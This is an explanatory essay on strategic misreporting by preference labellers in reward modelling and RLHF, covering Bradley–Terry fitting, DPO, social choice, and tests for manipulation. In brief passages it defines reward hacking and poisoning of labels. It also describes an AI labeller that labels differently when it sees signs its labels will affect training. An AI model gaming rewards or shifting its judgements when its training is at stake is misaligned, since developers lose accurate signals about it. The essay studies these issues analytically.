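# Strategic misreporting in preference labelling and reward modelling

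## How preference labels become a reward signal

Reward modelling is a method of training AI systems on judgements of their work. People, and increasingly other AI systems, compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a model that predicts those choices and can score any output, and they train the original system to produce outputs that score higher. When the judgements come from people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all use it, according to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026).

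Strategic misreporting enters at the start of this chain, when a labeller chooses between outputs. A labeller who cares how the finished system behaves may choose an output to push the system in a direction they like, even when the other output is the honest answer to the developer's question. Whether that works, and for whom, depends on how the choices are turned into a score.

### From two outputs to a score

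Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job for a riskier one in another city. Output A recommends the move, while output B lays out the considerations and declines to recommend anything. A labeller reads both and picks one. The record of that choice, such as "A over B, for this prompt", is a preference label.

Developers ask labellers which response is better because such questions have no answer key. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models that developers can build the pairs automatically when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or an instruction to reply in lowercase. Those pairs involve no labeller who could misreport. Preference labels cover much of the rest, such as tone, clarity and which of two poems is better.

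Some labelling screens let labellers show how strongly they prefer one response. The one for Anthropic's early Claude models had an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But Lambert says almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the data no longer distinguishes a labeller who barely prefers A from one who finds B appalling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, suggests a dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs.

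To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of someone preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A has a score of 1 and B a score of 0, the chance that a labeller picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same chance. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's score is 3 higher, it is about 95%.

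Developers run this formula backwards. They have the choices and want the scores, so they search for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a procedure that statisticians know as maximum likelihood. In the form that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives, each label adds a cost of

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

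and training lowers the average cost. With scores of 1 and 0, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. Differentiating the cost shows how hard each label pulls on the gap: the force is one minus the probability that the model had given to that choice. A label for A, which the model expected, widens the gap with a force of 0.27. A label for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. If 100 labellers compare this pair and 73 of them pick A, then 73 weak pulls one way balance 27 strong pulls the other way, and the gap settles at about 1.

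That picture of separate scores is slightly simplified. A real reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the model's internal representation of a prompt and an output into a single number. Every label adjusts parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so a labeller's choice about the job question also shifts the scores of outputs that no labeller has compared. Developers need this to happen because, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the labels cover only a sparse set of comparisons by a small set of people, and the fitted model has to extend to new outputs, new prompts and a wider population.

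Reward models also fit preference labels loosely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats 68–75% accuracy on labels outside the training set as good, and warns that higher accuracy often means the model has learned quirks of the labelling. Even a good reward model therefore gets a quarter or more of these labels wrong, and a label that somebody chose for its effect would be one of many such mismatches.

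### From the score to a changed system

The scores that the reward model supplies during further training are the reward signal. The system in training is the policy: a rule that, given a prompt, assigns a probability to each possible output. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise the average score, while a penalty keeps it close to the policy it started from, $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

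$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that without this penalty, the policy drifts towards outputs on which the reward model is wrong and earns high scores for degenerate text. This is called reward hacking.

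If training reaches the exact optimum, the new policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

If a chatbot used to give A and B equally often and the scores stay at 1 and 0, then with $\beta=1$ it now gives A 73% of the time, which matches the labellers' split. With $\beta=5$ it gives A more than 99% of the time. Even a 55–45 split, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.2, becomes 73–27 at $\beta=5$. (These values of $\beta$ are illustrative.) Halpern and colleagues make the general point that when $\beta$ is large, a small gap moves a lot of probability, so an error that looked minor in the reward model can grow in the policy. A labeller on the losing side of a close contest therefore has more to gain from tipping it when $\beta$ is large.

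Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the optimum above and solves for the reward. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an output is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$, that is, how much more probable the output has become than it was at the start, on a log scale. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the constant cancels, since only the gap between scores matters. What remains is a cost that developers can compute from the policy's own probabilities:

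$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO trains the policy directly on the same labels, and a single score still underlies all of them, though it is now implicit. Rawat concludes that DPO inherits the whole problem of whose preferences count, and anyone who can change the labels can still influence how the system behaves.

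### One score for many people

A record in a typical preference dataset has three parts: a prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output. The labeller's name is not among them. What the fit responds to is the average across everyone. For $n$ labellers, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes this pooled win probability as

$$\bar{p}(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i(A \succ B)$$

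where $P_i$ is the chance that labeller $i$ picks A.

Suppose the pooled figure for the job question is 73%. Every labeller might lean mildly towards A and pick it 73 times in 100. Or 73 labellers in 100 might always pick A, while the other 27 always pick B because they think a chatbot shouldn't tell people to quit their jobs. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases. We also can't tell from the pooled figure whether the 27 care much more than the 73 do. Halpern and colleagues show that comparisons of this kind cannot, in general, identify the output with the highest social welfare, meaning here the average of the labellers' utilities, because two populations can make identical choices and still differ in which output has the highest average.

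Standard practice treats the labellers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. For questions on which people mostly agree, this seems fine. For the job question it amounts to settling a dispute, and the fitting procedure settles it without anyone having chosen how. In the language of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, the fit is an aggregation rule: a procedure, explicit or implicit, that turns many people's reports into one ranking, reward or policy. (Under idealised conditions it ranks outputs exactly as the Borda count does, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.)

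Fitting one score to everyone's preferences causes problems even when all the labels are honest. Three labellers, each with consistent preferences, can produce a majority for A over B, another for B over C, and a third for C over A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the fitted scores must fail to match at least one of the majorities. Halpern and colleagues review a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that must be a linear function of fixed features of the outputs. It shows that the fitted reward can rank one output above another even when every labeller prefers the second. This happens because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons, and other comparisons can have more weight in the overall fit than the unanimous one.

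Before fitting a reward model, many prominent systems also reduce several labels on the same pair to a majority vote. This changes the implicit rule again, so that outputs rank by how many majority contests they win. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests using three labellers per pair and discarding pairs on which fewer than 70% agree. Since two out of three is only 67%, only unanimous pairs survive. This gives each labeller a veto, presumably unintended, over whether a comparison stays in the dataset.

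Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to treat disagreement among labellers depends on their role. If they stand in for the developers and apply the developers' standards, disagreement is mostly error, and a majority vote is a sensible way to remove it. If the aim is to estimate what a community finds offensive, the split in opinion is part of what needs to be estimated, and a majority vote discards it.

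### Who labels, and what they may want

Rawat lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labellers, and adds that the platform's contracting process determines who gets to label. The mix of motives varies with the source of the labels.

Contract workers remain one of the main sources of preference labels. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July 2026, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The handbook's rule of thumb for human labels is $2–5 per comparison. Lambert says that a typical contract runs to about $500,000 and that much of the first batches is wasted while buyer and vendor settle what they want. Companies normally keep their detailed instructions to labellers internal. A contractor presumably wants pay for reasonable effort and wants the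 work to continue. A contractor paid per comparison earns the most per hour by giving the quickest defensible answer. If the developer checks labels against its own answers or those of other labellers, both common checks according to Coyne, the contractor also has a reason to guess those answers. These incentives apply whether or not the contractor cares how the chatbot turns out. Lambert still considers it an open question whether paid labellers follow their instructions or their own values.

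Unlike paid labellers, users earn nothing for their feedback and have to live with the result. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked them to choose. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the training material for Claude Opus 5, and separately states that chats may enter training when a user sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise agrees to share data. Data from employees' use of internal models may also be included. A user who is tired of refusals could mark down every one, including those they privately think were right. Each user has only a tiny influence, which weakens the motive to misreport but doesn't remove it, because a click takes almost no effort.

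People who join a public labelling panel probably care about the outcome, since they are there to get their views into the system. Coyne describes such a panel as a representative sample of the population that labels with some authority of its own, a sort of "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer reasons to act even when the developer disagrees. Developers would have to consent to this, and he thinks they seldom do so explicitly. Public voting already happens at scale on Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. Its purpose is to rank models, but it also sells such comparisons to companies, a business that reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, by Lambert's figures. Developers whose models are ranked there have an obvious stake in the votes.

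AI models can also label preferences. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues published in 2022, a language model compares outputs against a short list of written principles. Later work had an off-the-shelf model label the pairs directly, and reported results on a par with human labels for summaries and dialogue. AI labellers are attractive because they cost less. The handbook puts their price at a tenth of a person's, with 85–90% agreement with human choices. Many developers combine human and AI feedback. For example, *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi's reading of that model's system card, reports that the model's training used both. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used no human annotators for its RLHF dataset, although people still ranked outputs to test the reward model.

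An AI labeller can affect the reward signal if its choices consistently favour some result, even though it has no pay or working hours to give it a reason to cut corners and may not want anything at all. Rawat's account of these methods suggests that such a bias could come from the written principles or from the labelling model's own training data. Self-rewarding loops deserve particular attention because the model supplies judgements for its own further training, which makes it both labeller and policy.

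The Bradley–Terry fit handles all these sources alike, treating each label as a noisy reading of what somebody prefers. But in the job question, a labeller told to pick the more helpful reply might mark B even though she thinks A is more helpful, because she also thinks chatbots should stop steering people's lives and expects most of the other labellers to pick A. Her label enters the pool anonymously. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, it narrows the gap with a force of 0.73, exactly as it would if she had meant it. What happens to the reward signal, and to everyone else with labels in the pool, when labellers choose their labels for the effect?

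## Sincere, mistaken, careless and strategic labels

Whether that labeller misreported depends on what the developer asked her. If the developer had asked which reply the chatbot ought to give, instead of which was more helpful, her label of B would have been honest, with no change in her opinions.

Voting theory also requires an agreed way to represent preferences before anyone can be said to misrepresent them. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, describes strategic voting as securing an outcome one prefers by misrepresenting one's preferences. He calls any scheme that makes an outcome depend on people's individual actions a game form. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, explains that a bare game form cannot be manipulated, because nothing in it marks one action as the honest one. To define manipulation, we have to add a function for each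 participant that maps their preferences to the action that honestly represents them.

In an election this function is so obvious that hardly anyone mentions it: you write down your ranking. In preference labelling, the developer's question has to supply it. Let $v_i$ stand for everything labeller $i$ thinks about a pair of outputs, and let $\sigma_q$ pick out of $v_i$ the answer to question $q$. Labeller $i$'s label $\ell_i$ is sincere if

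$$\ell_i=\sigma_q(v_i)$$

and it is a strategic misreport if $\ell_i\neq\sigma_q(v_i)$ and she chose it to get a result she prefers. She doesn't have to be right. A labeller who believes that a wrong drug dosage is correct, and marks that reply as the more accurate one, is mistaken but sincere.

### What the developer asked

Coyne calls the three roles that labellers can play extension, evidence and authority. Each comes with its own kind of question.

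Extension means that labellers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. OpenAI's researchers worked this way on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and they used 75% agreement with their own answers as a soft cut-off when selecting labellers. Suppose the guidelines for such a project tell labellers to prefer replies that leave major life decisions to the user, and reply B does this but reply A does not. A labeller who finds the rule patronising and thinks A is better should still mark B, because the developer wants to know which reply better fits the guidelines. If she marks A in the hope of making the chatbot bolder, she is misreporting strategically, even though she really does prefer A.

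Labellers provide evidence when the developer wants to learn something from them. Coyne puts a 2022 Anthropic project in this category because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. In that project, the labeller who dislikes the guideline should mark A. If she marks B because she guesses the company would like it, her label is insincere, even if she thinks she is doing her job. The evidence can also be about other people's opinions. If the question is whether most people would find a joke offensive, a labeller who laughed at it may have to mark it as offensive.

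With authority, as on a public labelling panel, a label is a small decision about the system. Questions of this type ask what the system should be able to produce. Here is how the labeller from the job question would answer each kind honestly:

| The developer's question | What she thinks about it | Her sincere label |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply best fits our policy? (extension) | The guidelines leave big decisions to the user | B |
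| Which reply is more helpful? (evidence about a fact) | A helps this user more | A |
| Which reply would most people prefer? (evidence about a community) | Most people like direct advice | A |
| Which reply should the chatbot give? (authority) | Chatbots shouldn't steer people's lives | B |

Authority leaves the least room for misreporting, because the developer is asking for what a strategic labeller cares about. But a label also shifts scores on other prompts, so a labeller could still choose a reply she thinks is wrong for this user in order to make the chatbot more cautious in general.

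Developers and participants may also disagree about whether participants are voting or providing evidence of their opinions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people on how models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out its models' intended behaviour, and made changes in response to the disagreements. Since OpenAI kept the final say, the answers look more like evidence of public opinion than votes. A participant who believed she was voting would have had some reason to overstate her view.

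Labelling instructions are often ambiguous. InstructGPT's labellers had to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a labeller could take this to mean applying company policy, her own standards or the community's, and he thinks many, if not most, published instructions have similar problems. He suggests that this partly explains why labellers so often disagree. A strategic labeller who wants B to win can also exploit the ambiguity by adopting a reading on which B is the honest answer. Asking for reasons helps a little. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria from the crowd, so that others can inspect why people preferred a response. But a labeller can choose her stated reasons strategically too.

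Coyne reads Constitutional AI as a mixture in which developers extend their judgement by writing the principles and the model draws on its training data to interpret the words in them. For an AI labeller, one workable stand-in for "what the labeller thinks" is the answer the model gives when nothing indicates that its label will affect training. If the model labels the same question differently when it has signs that the label will affect training, the difference can count as a misreport without anyone having to decide whether the model wants something.

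### Five sources of a wrong label

Even when the question is clear, the developer may get a label that doesn't answer it properly. This can happen in at least five ways, which call for different remedies.

| Source | Motive | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | None; the labeller has an answer and slips | Errors in both directions, mostly on close pairs, which go away on a second look |
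| No real opinion | To be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant | Answers that change when the same item comes back, even though the labeller is paying attention |
| Low effort | To save time | Fast answers that follow position or length, with mistakes on easy pairs too |
| Strategic misreport | To get a result the labeller prefers, usually a change in the trained system | Departures in one direction on the topics she cares about, repeated if the item comes back, and good work elsewhere |
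| Poisoning | To damage or redirect the model, whatever the poisoner's own taste in outputs | Whatever pattern serves the attack, such as a block of reversed choices or a cluster around one phrase |

One would expect these traces from the motives, and they show up only across many labels. A single "B over A" on the job question could be sincere, mistaken, careless or strategic.

Random error is the only one of the five that the Bradley–Terry model describes well. The model treats mistakes as more likely when two outputs have similar scores, and as independent of everything else. Having no real opinion is different, because there is no true preference to misreport. Survey researchers call the resulting answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the idea to a 1964 study by Converse, who found that the same people's answers to the same political questions,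 months apart, correlated only weakly. Answers shift dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option, which a two-button labelling screen lacks.

Careless and strategic labellers both gain something, but a careless labeller gains by not reading and doesn't care which reply she picks. A strategic labeller has probably read both replies closely, because she needs to know which choice serves her, so she may pass every attention check.

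Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish strategic labellers from the adversaries in work on corrupted data. Researchers in that area typically assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the records, sometimes including the outputs as well as the labels, and study how well training can do despite this. A strategic labeller can only choose labels and wants something particular from the finished system, which makes her more predictable. If the developer changes the aggregation rule so that misreporting no longer gets her what she wants, she has no reason to do it, whereas an attacker who wants to wreck the model would continue.

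The hardest case to tell from strategic misreporting is a sincere labeller who reads the question differently from others. The table omits this case because she is sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three labellers who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive and actionable, respectively. Each applies her reading consistently, so her labels lean in one direction and stay the same when she is asked again, as a strategic labeller's would. Repeating items won't separate the two, but an interview about how she reads the question might.

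### How much of the data is opinion

All of this assumes that labellers usually have an answer to give, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt, at least for judgements about values. They place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about a person's values, to genuine preferences. Preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind fall in between. They treat artefacts, where somebody misread the task or the scale, as a separate category.

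To locate a response on the scale, they ask for it more than once and see whether it holds:

- Temporal consistency compares a person's answers to the same item at different times. Low consistency suggests a non-attitude.
- Framing consistency compares answers to the same request in different words. Low consistency suggests a constructed preference.
- Order consistency compares answers when the two responses swap places, which catches people who settle for the first acceptable option.
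- Cross-item consistency compares answers to different items that involve the same value.

They ran parts of this programme on two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains scores that 1,500 crowdworkers in many countries gave to chatbot replies. Each score is linked to a pseudonymous ID, and the crowdworkers had no guidelines about what makes a reply good. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate all 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, using their own values and judgement. Both projects collected participants' own views, so a sincere rating is what the person thinks. Neither analysis uses choices between pairs, and PluriHarms participants rated users' requests without seeing any replies, so the findings bear on preference labels only indirectly.

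Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine view that hadn't settled.

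I would be wary of the 57% that the non-attitudes make up.

The figure is a share of contradictory answers only, and it rests on the coders' judgement. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. A bored participant would give the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Boredom is therefore unlikely to explain every inconsistency, but it could still explain those on prompts such as "Hello".

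PluriHarms has no repeated items, so the comparison there used similar prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words. For these pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Most people were fairly consistent, but a sizeable minority reacted strongly to phrasing.

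According to the paper's abstract, dropping the inconsistent labellers flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. The appendix supports smaller effects. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five labellers at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The abstract's 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two figures, so filtering out the inconsistent half would flip about 11%. Likewise, 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by roughly half of that, or between six and seven points. These are still large effects for a choice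 about data cleaning. Dropping the less consistent labellers raises the average harm rating, because the more consistent ones rated prompts as more harmful.

The measure behind these figures can make a strategic labeller look more consistent than a careful one. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of an equal number of that person's ratings picked at random. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful labeller who separates mild privacy prompts from serious ones will have a high ratio and look inconsistent. A labeller who gives 100 to every privacy prompt, because she wants models to refuse them all, has a ratio of zero. A developer who filters for consistency would keep her and might drop the careful labeller.

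### What there is to misreport

These results complicate the idea that each labeller has a true preference and either reports it or doesn't. The idea seems reasonable when the options clearly differ in quality, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labelling tasks are like this. People with a motive to misreport probably also have firmer views than average on the topic, since they need to know what they want.

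When people construct their preferences as they label, a label is sincere if it matches what the labeller thinks at that moment. The participant who gave the Kanye answer 87 and later 54 may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. In that case both scores were sincere, and a developer can't treat the difference between them as evidence of dishonesty.

When a labeller has no opinion on a question, $\sigma_q(v_i)$ is undefined, so her label can't depart from it. She can still label strategically. Suppose she is asked which of two summaries of a tax rule is more accurate, and she has no idea. She wants chatbots to be brief, so she marks the shorter one, and does the same on the next 50 pairs. No single label contradicts anything she believes, but together the labels mislead, because an honest labeller with no idea about accuracy would have no reason to favour the shorter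 summary every time.

### Honest labels as draws from a distribution

Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty at this collective level. In their model, labeller $i$ values an output according to a list of its features $\phi$, and her parameter $\theta_i^*$ gives the weight she puts on each feature. The reward she gets from output $a$ in response to prompt $s$ is $\langle\theta_i^*,\phi(s,a)\rangle$, the weighted sum. If she is truthful, her labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model with those weights. If she misreports, she picks other weights $\tilde\theta_i$ and labels as a person with those weights would:

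$$o\sim P_{\theta_i^*}\ \text{(truthful)}\qquad\qquad \tilde o\sim P_{\tilde\theta_i}\ \text{(misreporting)}$$

Suppose a labeller's true weights put A ahead of B by 1, as in the job question. Over 100 comparisons like this one, she would pick A about 73 times if she labelled truthfully and about 95 times if she labelled as though the gap were 3. The second set of labels exaggerates her preference, but nobody could say which of the 95 are false, because an honest labeller would also pick A most of the time. The tax-rule labeller also departs from her true weights. Her true weight on length, as far as accuracy goes, is zero, but she labels as if it were large.

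By their definition, a method is strategyproof if a labeller can never get a better result, on average over the random draws, by using false weights instead of her true ones. They didn't define misreporting label by label, for instance by letting labellers flip labels after drawing them, because they say that would blur strategic manipulation with "post hoc noise correction".

The worry is justified within their model. Suppose the truthful labeller, with 73 labels for A and 27 for B, reviews the 27 before submitting, decides that A was better after all, and changes them. She has corrected her own noise if the 27 were slips, but hidden real variation in how the replies struck her if they reflected it. Either way, the reward model gets 100 labels for A, and a reward gap fitted to her labels alone would grow without limit unless something else in training limited it. She has overstated how much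 she prefers A, possibly without meaning to.

Outside the model, it is easier to tell a correction from a manipulation. A correction moves a label towards the labeller's answer to the question, while a manipulation moves it away to get a particular result. The two are hard to distinguish in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model because it treats the random draw itself as the truthful report, with no separate answer to compare it with. Their reason therefore justifies a modelling choice, but it doesn't show that a single label can't be a misreport.

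The choice also has a drawback, because in their model the same weights determine both how much a labeller cares and how noisy she is. A meticulous labeller who mildly prefers A and always marks it is answering honestly. But her labels look like those of someone with a very strong preference for A, and by their definition she has misreported.

The definition also leaves out narrow misreports. A labeller might answer 990 comparisons honestly and reverse ten on one political topic. Unless the features single out that topic, no single set of weights would produce this pattern, so a guarantee against false weights doesn't directly cover it. Fitting separate weights to each labeller, as their own method does, may limit what she gains, since the same fit includes her 990 honest labels. But a labeller who cares about only one topic has little reason to misreport on anything else.

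## Whether responding to other labellers' labels is manipulation

The labeller in the job question marked B partly because she expected most of the others to pick A. If she had expected B to win by a wide margin, she might have marked A, the reply she thinks is more helpful. Her opinion of the two replies would be the same in both cases.

A label can depend on other people's labels without being manipulative. Seeing those labels can give a labeller a reason to push the result one way, but it can also teach her something about the outputs. For example, a colleague's label may make her look again and notice a wrong drug dosage, and changing her answer for that reason isn't manipulation.

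### Manipulation at a given set of reports

Social choice theorists define manipulation against one particular set of reports. Hold fixed what everyone except labeller $i$ reports, and call it $\ell_{-i}$. Let $u_i$ measure how much she likes the result that the aggregation rule produces. Her misreport $\ell_i$ is a manipulation if

$$u_i(\ell_i,\ell_{-i})>u_i(\sigma_q(v_i),\ell_{-i})$$

where $\sigma_q(v_i)$ is, as before, her sincere answer. In words, she likes the result better than the one that honesty would have brought her. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, call the largest gain of this kind a participant's regret. If her regret is zero, honesty is the best she can do against those reports. (Under a strategyproof rule, regret is zero for everyone, whatever the others report.)

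Suppose three labellers score a reply from 0 to 10 and the developer takes the mean. One of them thinks the reply deserves a 6 and wants the mean to be 6. The table shows what she should report, depending on the other two scores.

| The others' scores | Mean if she honestly gives 6 | Her best report | Mean after that report | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 3.33 | 10 | 4.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 and 4 | 4.67 | 10 | 6 | 1.33 |
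| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 and 7 | 6.67 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 9 and 9 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Her best report is 18 minus the sum of the other two scores, or the nearest end of the scale if that number falls outside it. She thinks the reply deserves a 6 in every row, but her report ranges from 10 to 0.

The definition doesn't require deceit, harm or intention. If she announces to the room that she is giving a 10 because the others were too harsh, it is still manipulation. It is also manipulation if the reply deserves a 6 and her 10 makes the mean more accurate, or if her finger slips and she types 10 instead of 6. Conversely, a strategic misreport can fail to be a manipulation. If she gives a 10 because she expects two 4s, but the others give two 9s, the mean is 9.33. An honest rating would have made it 8, which is closer to what she wanted.

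That risk is one reason successful manipulation is hard. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) notes that a manipulator generally has to know her own preferences, everyone else's preferences and how the rule works. A labeller usually knows what she wants, guesses what the others think, and has only a vague idea of how the developer will fit the scores.

Some philosophers define a strategic vote more narrowly. Poama (2025), in *Still unsure who to vote for?*, describes it as an inner compromise in which voters sacrifice something of moral or political value by abandoning their favourite. He suggests that a voter who feels no regret, disappointment or shame about voting for the better-placed party is probably undecided rather than strategic. By that standard, a contractor who types 10 without any such feeling isn't strategic. This may describe reluctant voters well, but her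 label raises the mean to 6 however she feels about it, so a definition that doesn't depend on feelings is more useful for labelling.

### A test for responding to the pool

To apply the definition, we need to know what the labeller wants. We need to know less to apply a counterfactual test, which checks whether her label would change if the other labellers' labels changed but what they reveal about the outputs stayed the same.

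Keeping that information fixed is awkward because labels normally reveal something about the reply. If two careful colleagues score a reply 4, it may have a flaw that she missed. Suppose instead that she knows her colleagues gave 4s, but the software has mistakenly recorded them as 9s and nobody will correct the record. Her colleagues' opinions haven't changed, so she has learned nothing new about the reply. If she now switches from 10 to 0, she is responding to the change in the pool.

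Labeller $i$'s label can be written as $\ell_i=f(E_i,\ell_{-i})$, where $E_i$ is all her evidence about the outputs, including whatever she has inferred from other people's opinions, and $\ell_{-i}$ is the other labels in the pool. She responds to the pool if, for the same $E_i$, some change in $\ell_{-i}$ would change $\ell_i$.

The labeller who learned about the dosage isn't manipulating. She reread the text because of her colleague's label and found the error herself, and the dosage would still be wrong even if the colleague's label had been recorded incorrectly. A labeller who simply trusts a colleague with medical training isn't manipulating either, although how far she should trust him is a question for the theory of juries.

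The test can show that a labeller's answers depend on other labellers' labels, but not why. Suppose a contractor gets a bonus for matching the majority. If the recorded majority switches from A to B, he switches too, and the test flags him even though he may not care how the chatbot turns out. He is misreporting for money, and he pulls the scores towards the majority, whereas the labeller who gave a 10 was pulling them away from it.

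The test also misses some plain misreports. In a comparison between two outputs, a label for B pushes the score gap towards B whatever the other labellers have chosen. A labeller who wants B to score as high as possible will mark B every time, even if she thinks A is more helpful, and no clerical error will change her label. The test catches her only if she lies only when she needs to, as the labeller in the job question seems to do, or if she wants a middling score, such as a mean of 6.

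Some responses involve no false label. Suppose the labeller in the job question won't lie but can skip comparisons. With a score gap of 1, an honest label for A would pull the gap further towards A with a force of 0.27, and a false label for B would pull it the other way with a force of 0.73. Skipping exerts no pull, so compared with answering honestly, it has a little over a quarter of the effect of lying. If she skips only when A is already ahead, she is responding to the pool, even though every label she submits is true. Skipping wouldn't help the labeller in the averaging example, because an honest 6 never moves the mean away from 6.

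A user who chooses which prompts to give a chatbot has similar freedom. If she wants shorter answers and sees that earlier raters favoured long ones, she can ask many simple factual questions, where brevity is better, and label every pair honestly. This resembles setting the agenda, which Dowding and van Hees count as part of manipulation alongside strategic voting. The test can cover both cases if we apply it to everything a labeller decides, including whether to answer and what to ask, but the definition of manipulation can't cover this user's case because she has misreported nothing.

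Testing labellers individually can miss manipulation by a group. Suppose seven labellers settle the job question by majority vote. Five of them think A is more helpful, but two of those five want the chatbot to give B. If only one of the two switches, A still wins by four to three, but if both switch, B wins by four to three, so they can manipulate the result only together. If they have promised each other to mark B regardless, neither would change her label in response to a clerical error, and an individual test would find no manipulation by either. We have to treat the pair as one participant and ask whether its labels would change if those of the other five did. This fits Dowding and van Hees's definition of manipulation, which covers groups as well as individuals.

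### Datasets that depend on earlier labels

A dataset has no goals, so it has no $u_i$ and can't manipulate. But later labels often depend on earlier ones by design, and the counterfactual test can still detect this dependence.

In second-round labelling, a project shows labellers the first-round results and lets them revise their labels. Suppose a 73–27 split on the job question becomes 85–15. Some of the twelve who switched may have noticed something they had missed, while others may have disliked being in the minority. The developer can see who switched and in which direction only if it keeps both rounds, and even then it can't see why.

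Adjudication brings in a third labeller when two disagree. Her label is collected only because theirs differ, so the dataset's later contents depend on its earlier ones even if she is honest. She also knows that her label will decide the outcome. When three labellers vote without seeing one another's choices, each is decisive only if the other two split, which happens in about 39% of cases if each labeller independently picks A 73% of the time. A labeller who cares about the outcome therefore has the most to gain from misreporting when she is the adjudicator.

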